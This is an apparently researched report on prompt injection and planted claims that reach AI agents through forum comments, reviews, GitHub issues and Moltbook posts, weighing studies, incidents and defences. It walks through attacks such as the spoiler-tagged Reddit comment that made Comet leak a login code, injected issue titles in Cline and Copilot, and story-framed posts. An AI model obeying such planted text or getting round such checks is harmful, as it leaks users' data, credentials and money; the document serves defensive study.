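An endorsement in this test could be as weak as calling the brand "worth considering". All ten agents were able to check the brand, but across all of them, they looked for independent evidence and opened a new source in only about 2% of cases. A warning about planted content raised that to 17%. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.8's endorsement rate on the simplest pages fell from 30% to 17%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 33%.

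Some models resisted false search results far better than others in a June 2026 test reported in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues). The researchers asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%, the highest rate among the 13 models.

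Luo and Chen found nearly the reverse in the same month. For each question, they gave 12 models ten pages, with the main real brand on the top three pages replaced by an invented one. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand least often, at 13% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The two tests differed in ways that probably explain much of this. In the first, the agents could search again, and the real brands were still on the remaining pages. In the second, the models had to work with the pages they received, and the alteration had removed a real favourite from the top three. The tests also covered different subjects. In Luo and Chen's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 20% of the false phones and computers but all of the false restaurants, and models generally did worst where they recognised few real brands. Some of Sonnet's resistance in the other study may also have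 been general caution, since it rejected the genuine agent program OpenClaw in eight of ten cases in a side test with no attack. A model's score on one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a comment about a different subject.

The studies give more consistent reasons to doubt that a single comment will usually be enough. Luo and Chen altered one page at a time for six of the models. The two most susceptible models recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases when the altered page came first in the results, but rates were between 1% and 4% when it came lower down. Luo and Chen had rewritten the brand throughout the page, which a commenter can't do. When they only added a promotional paragraph, which is closer to a forum comment, the attack was weaker on average, apparently because the page still mentioned real brands.

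Chen and colleagues found that success rose with the number of different sources making the claim, but repeating the same source made no difference. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a November survey, reports that current search agents follow up and cross-check, which often dilutes the effect of a single altered page. Cross-checking would help an agent less if it kept returning to the same thread, because it would read the same comment each time. However, recurrence measures how many questions lead to a page, not how often an agent encounters that page while answering one question.

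No published test measures both parts of the formula for a current commercial agent. The Cornell Tech figures for exposure come from open-source agents, and the 2026 figures for what happens after exposure come from collections of pages that researchers had prepared. Multiplying these figures would not produce a number that describes any product people use.

### Shop chatbots that read reviews

A stranger's text can also reach a model without a web search. Many small online shops add a customer service chatbot through a ready-made plugin that connects their website to a commercial language model. The plugin copies text from each shop's pages to give the chatbot product information, and it may also copy the customer reviews that often appear there.

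*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) studied 17 such plugins. The researchers found them on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 archive of the web, and on 17,474 by April 2025. When they installed the plugins on a test site, the copying tools in 15 of them copied text written by visitors as well as the shop's own. Some plugins search the copied text for passages relevant to a customer's question, while others put the whole page the customer is viewing into the context window.

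Neither method separates a product description from a review beneath it. Seven of the plugins also passed the copied text to the model with the same label as the developer's instructions. Developers train models to give text with that label the most authority, so a review could carry the same authority as an instruction from the shop.

The researchers then picked 100 real shops at random from those with a working chatbot built on the most widely used plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about complaints that customers had already posted, and 13 replied with details from the reviews. Because the researchers posted no reviews of their own, the test shows that strangers' text reached the chatbots, but not that anyone had exploited this.

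Kaya and colleagues state in their abstract that about 13% of e-commerce websites have exposed their chatbots to such text, but their sample supports that figure only for shops with a working chatbot from this one plugin. Among shops that displayed reviews, the share was 13 of 36, or 36%. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers.

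A review in a small shop will reach fewer people than a comment on a popular Reddit thread. But a shop's chatbot has far fewer pages to draw on than a web search does, so a review of a kettle could come up for a large share of the customers who ask about that kettle. The review may also be hard to trace, because most of the plugins show the shop owner the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, but not which text the answer came from. If the owner deletes the review, the chatbot may keep using its stored copy until the plugin next copies the page.

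## How a post turns into an action

A shop chatbot that repeats a false review can give a customer bad advice about a kettle, but the customer still decides whether to buy it. An agent with access to the customer's email and bank card could do much more damage after reading the same text. The formula from the Cornell Tech experiment therefore needs another factor when the result is an action and not just a sentence in a report:

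$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{attempt given exposure}) \times P(\text{completion given attempt})$$

Training a model to resist injections lowers the second factor, the chance that the agent tries to do what the attacker wants. The third factor depends on what the operator and user allow the agent to do and on whether anything stops it partway.

### From a false claim to changed code

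The mildest outcome of a planted claim is that an agent repeats it, for instance by telling a user that a certain antivirus program runs well on old laptops. If the agent also recommends the program, the user may lose money, but only if they choose to buy it. The agent needs no access for either beyond reading the web and replying.

To disclose private data, an agent needs access to that data, such as through an inbox, and a way to send it out. To spend money, it needs a payment card or an account at a shop. To change code, it needs permission to edit a project's files or run commands on the computer that builds the software. A change to popular software can reach everyone who installs the next version, including people who have never used an agent.

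This order follows how much power the agent needs, which doesn't always match how much harm results. A false claim about a supplement's dose could hurt someone far more than an unwanted purchase. Planted claims can also lead to the later outcomes. For example, an agent that believed the false refund email would spend money.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a simple test for the risk of one of these outcomes, data theft. An agent is at risk if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then trick it into looking up the data and sending it out. The third ability is easy to overlook because an agent can send data out by loading an image from a web address or giving the user a link to click.

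An operator can apply this test without guessing how an attacker will word a post. If the agent has no way to send anything out, it leaks nothing even if it obeys the attacker. Filters can't guarantee this. Willison notes that companies sell filters said to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that "very much a failing grade" in web security, where attackers keep trying until something gets through.

Any agent that reads UGC platforms has the untrusted content already, so the test comes down to the other two abilities.

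| What the agent does | What it needs besides reading the post | Whole trifecta needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a false claim | A way to reply to the user | No |
| Recommends a purchase | A way to reply to the user | No |
| Discloses private data | Access to the data and a way to send it out | Yes |
| Spends money | A card or a logged-in account | No |
| Changes code | Permission to edit files or run commands | No, unless the attacker has to steal credentials first |

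Willison offered his test as a way to prevent theft, so an agent can pass it and still buy the wrong product or delete a project's files. An operator who wants to prevent those outcomes has to check for them separately.

### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, made by the search company Perplexity. On 20 August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the rival browser company Brave, published an attack on it in *Agentic Browser Security*. The attack began with a Reddit comment in which they put their instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.

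The attack required a user who was logged in to Gmail to open the Reddit thread in Comet and click the button to summarise the page. Without further action from the user, Comet then looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

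Browsers have long had rules that stop one website from reading data on another. Those rules made no difference here because Comet acted as the user, who is allowed to open both Reddit and Gmail. All three parts of the trifecta were present: Gmail held the private data, and Reddit supplied both the untrusted content and a way to send the data out, since Comet could post there.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, so Brave published its findings the following week. It later added an update saying that Perplexity still had not fully fixed the flaw.

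Brave, which was building a similar assistant, suggested, among other things, that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the contents of the page. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, replied that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to make a model do this. He expected that no one could build such an assistant safely. Brave's attack was a demonstration, and its report describes no real victims.

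### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent running on Claude to sort and answer issue reports on GitHub. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt. The agent could read and edit files and run commands.

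Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026. He tried to reach the company three more times and got no reply that addressed the report, so he published it on 9 February. In every test, Claude Opus 4.5 had followed the instructions in his issue titles. In an update that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he stressed that he ran these tests on a copy of the project, never on Cline's own repository.

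The agent did not have the credentials to publish Cline, but it shared a store of files with another automated job that did. That job published a test version every night. Someone who controlled the agent could tamper with the shared files and wait for the nightly job to use them. The nightly credentials also worked for ordinary releases. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, but anyone with the stolen credentials could skip approval and publish directly.

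Cline removed the agent on the day Khan published. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials, and Khan forwarded the email to Cline. Cline replied that it had now cancelled all the old credentials. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry programmers download JavaScript packages from, and the exposed token still worked.

Early on 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the program TomWikiAssist ran on. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. By then, people had downloaded the altered one roughly 4,000 times, according to the security firm StepSecurity, cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

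The damage appears to have been small. Cline said that the release contained no malicious code and that its extensions for code editors were unaffected. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The attacker could have used the same access to install malware.

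The evidence that the break-in began with an issue title is good but indirect. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces it to one GitHub issue with an injection in its title. Cline also blamed the issue-sorting agent after its own investigation, according to a summary by Plushcap. When Khan published on 9 February, he had found signs of tampering from 31 January to 3 February but could not tell how the intruder had got in. If the same attacker left those signs, that person was active before Khan's post explained the flaw to the public.

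Checking only the agent for the trifecta would have understated the danger. The agent read untrusted text and could send data out, but the only important secret it could reach directly was a key for using Claude. The publishing credentials belonged to a different job, so Cline would have had to check everything the agent could influence.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that similar attacks worked on coding agents from three vendors. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces his post. The name "Comment and Control" is a play on "command and control", the term for the channel through which hackers direct computers they have taken over. In this attack the channel was GitHub, where the agents read Guan's text and published the stolen credentials.

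| Agent | Where the instructions were | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed code change | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked one command, updated its documentation and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | An issue, in text that GitHub does not display | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |

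A project was at risk if it ran one of these agents on text from strangers and kept credentials where the agent could reach them. Many projects don't expose credentials this way, because GitHub by default withholds them from jobs that handle code changes from outside copies of a project.

A forum comment reaches an agent only if someone asks a question and a search happens to return the thread. But many projects set their agents to start whenever someone opens an issue or proposes a change, so an attacker who does either is almost certain to reach the agent. Copilot was a partial exception, since a maintainer had to assign the issue to it. The maintainer would have seen only a harmless request, because the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display.

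GitHub had given Copilot three extra protections. It kept credentials away from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's work for credentials before uploading it and limited which websites the agent could contact. Guan got past all three. The limit on websites could not help much, because the agent has to upload its work to GitHub to be useful.

Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". He objected that blocking one command was not enough, since others could do the same thing. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published a security advisory, so people running older versions may not have known about the risk.

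Guan's attacks were also demonstrations, so Cline is the only one of the three cases in which someone used stolen access against real users. Other researchers have since found related flaws. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a public issue could make GitHub's newer agent system reveal the contents of an organisation's private projects. Microsoft found that Anthropic's Claude Code tool for GitHub could expose credentials after reading untrusted text. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at the Black Hat security conference in August showed attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own GitHub projects.

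### Taking permissions away

Giving the agent fewer powers is the surest way to limit the damage. Guan compares an agent to a new employee and argues that a company shouldn't give it production credentials to sort issue reports if it wouldn't give them to an intern. Khan advised Cline to let its agent read files and use a few GitHub commands, but not run other commands or edit anything. These limits would have stopped the attack he demonstrated, but they would also have made the agent less useful, because it couldn't have run the software to check whether a reported bug was real.

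For agents that handle private data, Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. OpenAI did something close to this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* because it relies on fixed rules rather than on an AI model that an attacker might also fool. OpenAI warns on its help page that an injection could still make an answer wrong, so the setting protects private data but doesn't prevent false answers, such as one that includes an invented restaurant.

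OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode removes some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison takes its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined thief.

Such limits can also have gaps. In Anthropic's Claude chat app, the tool for opening web pages could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used the links on a page to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had opened. This change makes the tool less useful for ordinary research, because the best source is often linked from one of those pages.

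Restricting an agent to a list of approved websites doesn't prevent data theft if an attacker can collect data from one of them. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to upload a user's files through an Anthropic address on the agent's approved list.

Operators can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack. Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that stolen credentials are of little use. A low limit on a shopping agent's card also limits losses, but it prevents the agent from booking an expensive flight.

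### Separating reading from acting

The Comet attack worked because clicking a button to summarise a page gave the assistant access to everything the user was logged in to. Chaikin and Sahib suggest keeping ordinary browsing separate from a mode in which the assistant can act, and making it hard to enter that mode by accident. Summarising a page doesn't require access to Gmail, so the restriction wouldn't hinder that task, but it would be less convenient for someone who wants to read about hotels and then book one.

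A stricter design uses two models. One receives only the user's request and plans what to do, and the other reads the untrusted pages but has no tools. The second model can return a fact, such as a price or a name, but can't add a step to the plan. Willison considers CaMeL, a similar research design, a credible approach to prompt injection.

This design makes the agent less flexible. A user who asks an agent to fix a printer by following the advice in a forum thread wants the thread to determine what the agent does, and the agent can't do that if its plan is made in advance. The design also gives little protection against planted claims. If the first model plans to book the best-reviewed restaurant and the second reports a name from a fake review, the agent will try to book the wrong restaurant while still following its plan.

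### Asking the user first

Many agents ask the user to approve an action before taking it. Chaikin and Sahib recommend this for anything sensitive, such as sending an email. This check can stop an attack at the last moment, but only if the user notices something is wrong.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid participants using Claude Code, its coding agent. Partway through each session, the testers replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. The participants may have been less careful than people working on their own computers, but the result fits a familiar pattern in which people who have to click "OK" every few minutes stop reading what they are approving.

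Claude Code now usually relies on auto mode instead. A separate model, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. Willison agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% would still have got through.

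An agent could also ask for confirmation only before rare, serious actions, which might make people read the requests more carefully. That would not help if the user can't see what the agent saw, as with the hidden text in the Copilot attack. Confirmation is weakest against planted claims. A user who has just read a report recommending an antivirus program will probably approve the purchase, because it looks like what they asked for.

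### Resistance rates in current models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection was among its largest safety gains over Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan test, the success rate for attacks on Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The Decoder gives 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic has since announced newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November.

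The best published result comes from a test of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison called for more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could catch every harmful software package an agent had instructions to install.

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the attempts were not fully independent. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and a true rate of about 4% would produce no successes about as often.

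A test also covers only the attacks its designers thought of. On 26 August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that the evaluation had not included. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that one version worked in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three of five and four of five, respectively. These samples are tiny, as Rehberger noted, but such results would be very unlikely if the true success rate were near zero.

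Even a genuinely low rate matters when many agents read the same post. Suppose each reading has a 0.1% chance of making an agent attempt what the attacker wants. Over 10,000 readings, the expected number of attempts is:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is more than 99.99%. A rate of 0.1% is also realistic. The 2.0% for Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test works out to about 0.13% per attempt if each of the 15 attempts had the same independent chance of success.

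But the readings are probably not independent. The agents all read the same words, and many run on the same model, so a post that fails once is likely to fail again. In the most extreme case, one post in every 1,000 would work on every agent, causing 10,000 attempts, and the rest would cause none. The average would still be ten attempts per post. Real posts probably fall in between, since agents also differ in their instructions, their users' questions and the other pages they have read. An attacker who tests posts in advance can discard the failures, so the average is a poor guide to what that attacker will achieve.

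These rates don't measure how often users encounter an attack, which also depends on how many such posts exist. Not every attempt causes harm, because the agent may lack the access it needs. If only one in ten of the agents reading the post had access to an inbox, about one of the ten expected attempts to steal email would succeed.

The rates also apply mainly to injected instructions. Planted claims succeed far more often, at least when the agent only has to recommend something. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed invented brands 30% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 agents that read simple false pages would produce about 3,000 endorsements, and no limit on the agents' permissions would prevent them.

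## How often such posts are found

The example of 10,000 agents reading one post assumes that someone has written the post and that agents keep retrieving it. Judging how realistic that is requires four separate counts: attempts posted, attempts read by an agent, attempts obeyed, and cases of harm. Each can be far smaller than the one before it. A hostile comment in a thread that no agent opens counts only as an attempt posted. An agent that obeys an order to print random numbers spoils one answer, and its user will probably notice.

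Nearly all the evidence from real websites is about attempted attacks rather than successful ones. Anyone can search public pages for suspicious text, but usually only the companies that run agents can see what the agents read and did. Researchers therefore tend to test in a laboratory whether agents obey such text, and none of the large searches counted victims.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

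Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed public count of posted attempts. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web, for a list of phrases. That half contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The search produced 27,860 matches, which they reviewed to confirm 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They also worked out who had put each instruction there.

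| Who wrote the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone with a listing on the site, such as a job advert | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A visitor, in a comment or similar post | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Comments account for only 1.8% of the instructions partly because operators repeat the same text more often than commenters do. An operator can set up an instruction once and have the server send it with every page. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information that browsers receive with a page but don't display. Hosts with operator-written instructions averaged 54 each, while hosts with instructions in comments averaged fewer than three. Counted by host, comments account for 81 of 285, or 28%.

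The share also depends on what counts as user-generated content. Users write most of the pages on job boards and marketplaces, so these are UGC platforms too, and including their listings raises the total to 19.4% of instructions. However, a new listing usually starts with no readers, so only the commenters had the advantage of writing on a page that was already popular.

### Hostile and defensive aims

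To study what the writers wanted, the researchers added 3,312 confirmed instructions from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. Of the combined 15,387 instructions, they labelled 8,894 (58%) as attempts to disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce random or endless text. They labelled 4,093 (27%) as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted work, 3,096 (20%) as attempts to expose bots, and 1,521 (10%) as promotion of a product, website or person. Only 13 instructions, on ten hosts, were meant to steal data.

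These figures add up to more than the total because one text can have several aims. For example, one instruction is both disruptive and defensive because it demands random numbers and also sets terms for companies that train models on the page. Many of the other disruptive instructions may also be defensive. Instructions for promotion and data theft, the ones most clearly meant to benefit the writer in ways that harm a user, make up about a tenth of the collection. Khodayari and colleagues didn't report the aims of the 220 comments separately, and commenters' aims could differ from those of site operators.

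Many of the instructions are also copies. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and one template appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts. The number of people who have tried this is therefore probably much smaller than the number of instructions.

### How long the instructions stayed up

The researchers looked for older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive. An injected instruction already appeared in 66% of the copies from a year earlier, 77% of those from six months earlier and 93% of those from three months earlier.

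The sample contains only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it leaves out anything a moderator deleted before then. The two-thirds figure is therefore not the share of new instructions that survive for a year.

A later check suggests that many instructions disappear sooner. In January 2026, the researchers reopened the pages that had instructions in ordinary page content rather than in headers or other background data. About 34% of those instructions were gone, for reasons such as expired listings and changed forms. Some sites may have shown a different page to the automated browser, although the researchers also checked by hand.

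Neither result gives a survival rate for comments, which moderators can delete one at a time.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these instructions work. They picked 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials.

The models obeyed in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to 1.1% when they received the page's HTML or a snapshot of its structure, and to 0.2% when they received the server's full raw response. Part of that drop came from models failing at the task. About a quarter of the raw responses caused an error, mostly because they were too long for the context window.

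Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-mini, were closed, meaning that their developers don't release them for download. Together they followed injected instructions in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%), compared with 4.2% for the smallest models. In six trials across all the models, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway.

The plain-text result is probably the most relevant to forum comments. Khodayari and colleagues think the other formats helped because they revealed that the instruction was hidden, and a comment in plain view contains no such clue. The trials measured only whether an instruction changed a summary, not what an agent with a payment card or an inbox would have done, or whether any agent had ever read these pages.

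### Google and Forcepoint

Google's researchers also ran the same search on several editions of Common Crawl. They matched common phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. The number of cases they classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google published no absolute numbers, so the 32% rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure also covers only three months, and one person copying a template across many pages could have caused much of the rise.

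Most of what Google found was unsophisticated. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and Google's example was a website author's experiment. Others were meant to make agents delete the files on a user's computer, but Google's researchers thought these were unlikely to work. They saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, but they expect attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

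The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week of April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. People copying a joke or an anti-scraping notice from each other would also produce this pattern.

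### Unit 42 and Zscaler

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more serious aims, based on telemetry (data that a company's security systems collect as they run). Irrelevant output was still the most common aim, at 28.6% of cases, but 14.2% of cases were attempts to destroy data and 9.5% were attempts to get past AI content moderation. Orders to run harmful commands made up only about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection.

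Much of this gap probably comes from the difference between the two samples, since a security company's systems concentrate on suspicious sites. Unit 42 did not publish the number of cases behind its percentages, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how common such pages are on the web as a whole.

All twelve of Unit 42's detailed examples were on websites, and none was in a forum comment. In a separate case from December 2025, a scam advert for "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real ad-checking system.

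Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns, one of which used a UGC platform, GitHub. In that campaign, the attacker built a fake documentation site for a Python library and told agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. A GitHub account had ten repositories that linked to this site and others like it. The repositories helped lead agents and programmers to the payload, so searching GitHub for the payload itself could miss the platform's role in the scam.

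Zscaler tested this site on an agent with a simulated payment tool and no spending limit. The agent paid when running on 4 of the 26 models. The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models judged the fake site genuine, each in a different set-up, but none did when the real site was available for comparison.

Zscaler called these results "measurable real-world impact", although the tests involved no real money and the company identified no victims. The cryptocurrency wallet in the licence scam had received payments, but they were larger than the scam's price. Zscaler suggested the payments might have come from earlier attacks.

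The companies' findings also overlap. The same fake running-shoe site appears in Unit 42's report and on Zscaler's list. Both Unit 42 and Khodayari et al. found an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Adding up the cases from different reports would therefore count some twice.

### What these searches miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that disallow crawlers. Google notes that this excludes most social media, including Facebook, LinkedIn and X, and plans to cover them in a separate study. Reddit also blocks simple automated requests, so the archive probably contains little of its recent discussion. This is a serious gap because more than half of the pages that the Cornell Tech agents retrieved from large UGC platforms came from Reddit.

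Phrase searches also find only the wording they include. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed instructions that were disguised, written in other languages or placed inside images, and call their count a lower bound. They found that 99% of the confirmed instructions told the model to abandon its task, but many of their search phrases were commands of this kind, so the figure partly reflects what they searched for.

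These searches miss almost all planted claims, such as the praise for the invented Austin restaurant. Moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and similar products, have complained of promotional posts meant to influence AI answers, but no large search has counted such posts.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments from 24 May to 23 June 2026 for 3,721 phrases. Excluding text from AI review tools and project owners left 123 candidates, of which seven remained after manual review.

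Seven such posts in a month is very few for GitHub, where a single issue can start an agent. But the GitHub researchers counted notices against AI as false matches, whereas Khodayari and colleagues included these notices if they gave an AI system an order. The GitHub researchers also concluded that keyword searches missed injections with other wording or in other languages, so they built a detector that doesn't rely on wording.

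### Moltbook, where the readers are agents

On most forums, posts written for AI agents also have a human audience, but Moltbook's intended audience is mostly agents. The Reddit-like site opened in late January 2026, and agents are meant to do the posting and commenting while humans watch. Agents check the site every 30 minutes by default, so a post that stays near the top is almost certain to reach some of them. Payloads should therefore be at least as common there as on other platforms.

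Estimates of how common such posts are vary more than a hundredfold, mainly because researchers counted different things. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used pattern matching to find 15,915 attacks of all kinds in the first nine days. It classed only 3.7% of these attacks as prompt injection, and those made up about one in 800 posts and comments. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 17 days of posts, and a security specialist reviewed the ones it flagged as malicious. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) reports a much higher share of "adversarial" content in a larger collection. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) relied mainly on keywords and included promotional posts.

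| Study | Material | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Prompt injection | 0.1% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Explicitly malicious posts, including scams | 1.5% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Keyword matches, including promotion | 10.1% |
| *Behind the Prompt* | 370,737 posts | Adversarial content | 12.8% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.3% |

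Keane's dataset is freely available, but its headline figures need care. The paper gives an injection rate of 18.85% for its first, smaller sample, but 4,209 injections among 47,735 items is 8.8%. The larger sample had a rate of 10.07%, and Keane attributes the apparent fall to one very active account that produced 27% of the first sample's injections. With the corrected figure, the rate rose between the two samples. About two-thirds of the injections in the first sample were counted as attempts to give the reader a new identity, but phrases about pretending to be someone else could easily appear in harmless posts on a forum where agents play characters.

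The 10a Labs study is stronger because of its specialist review, but even its 1.5% covers the whole malicious category, which includes cryptocurrency scams and false predictions of civilisational collapse as well as payloads. The figure also seems to leave out most of the largest injection campaign that 10a Labs found, 1,884 posts that tried to make agents upvote and follow accounts. The largest group of similar posts in the malicious category held only about 200, so the classifier probably put most of the campaign in the manipulation category.

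Two accounts posted all 1,884 of that campaign's messages on 31 January, and 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both. Those messages make up 0.8% of the 17-day collection, so one person can noticeably change the rate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites a separate assessment that flagged 506 prompt injections in the site's first 72 hours.

People influence Moltbook's posts more than the site's design suggests. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces most of the site's viral themes to accounts that showed signs of human involvement. People could also post through agents' accounts using ordinary scripts. This weakens claims about what AI agents choose to write, but an agent that reads a malicious post faces the same risk whoever wrote it.

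### Posts that agents read and acted on

Moltbook also provides rare evidence of how agents respond to posts outside a laboratory. Zhang, Mei and colleagues examined replies to posts they had classed as attacks and found that 4.9% were compliant. In 7.5% of replies, agents warned about the post or reported it, and in 17.0% they discussed it as philosophy. But a compliant reply is only text, and it doesn't show that the agent carried out the post's instructions.

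The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* describes a live experiment by Stav Cohen and Joao Donato of the security company Zenity Labs. They published posts linking to a harmless page they controlled and recorded who visited. Within a week, the page had received visits from more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints (the connections through which agents reach the internet). The researchers conclude that each visit came from an agent that had read a post and followed the link on its own.

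This measures how often agents both read a post and opened its link. It doesn't measure what share of the agents that read a post obeyed it, because nobody knows how many ignored the link. The researchers also used several accounts and coordinated upvotes to make the posts more visible. Opening a link is a small step that many agents take routinely, and far fewer might have sent money or revealed a password.

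In laboratory tests on GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, simple injections mostly failed, but posts written as stories, such as one about a security audit, were highly effective. The posts that drew the most interaction ended with open questions and used terms already in the agents' context. Searches for common injection phrases would probably miss posts like these.

### Whether comments are rare or hard to find

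The 127 pages with instructions in comments would be easier to interpret if the total number of pages with comments were known. If one in twenty of the 1.2 billion pages had comments, about two per million of those pages would have instructions in the comments, compared with about six per million for operator-written instructions across the whole archive. Instructions in comments would then look less rare than their 1.8% share suggests, but both rates would still be tiny.

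Even if Khodayari and colleagues missed 99 out of every 100 instructions in comments, the true rate under the same assumption would be only about 200 per million, or 0.02%. The seven cases on GitHub and the 0.1% estimate for Moltbook also suggest that openly worded orders to AI agents are uncommon, even where many agents read. Few comments containing such orders have therefore been found on the open web mostly because they are rare.

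That conclusion doesn't extend to Reddit, Facebook or X, which the searches barely covered. It also doesn't apply to planted claims, such as false recommendations. The phrase searches would return the same low count for these even if they were far more common than injected instructions.

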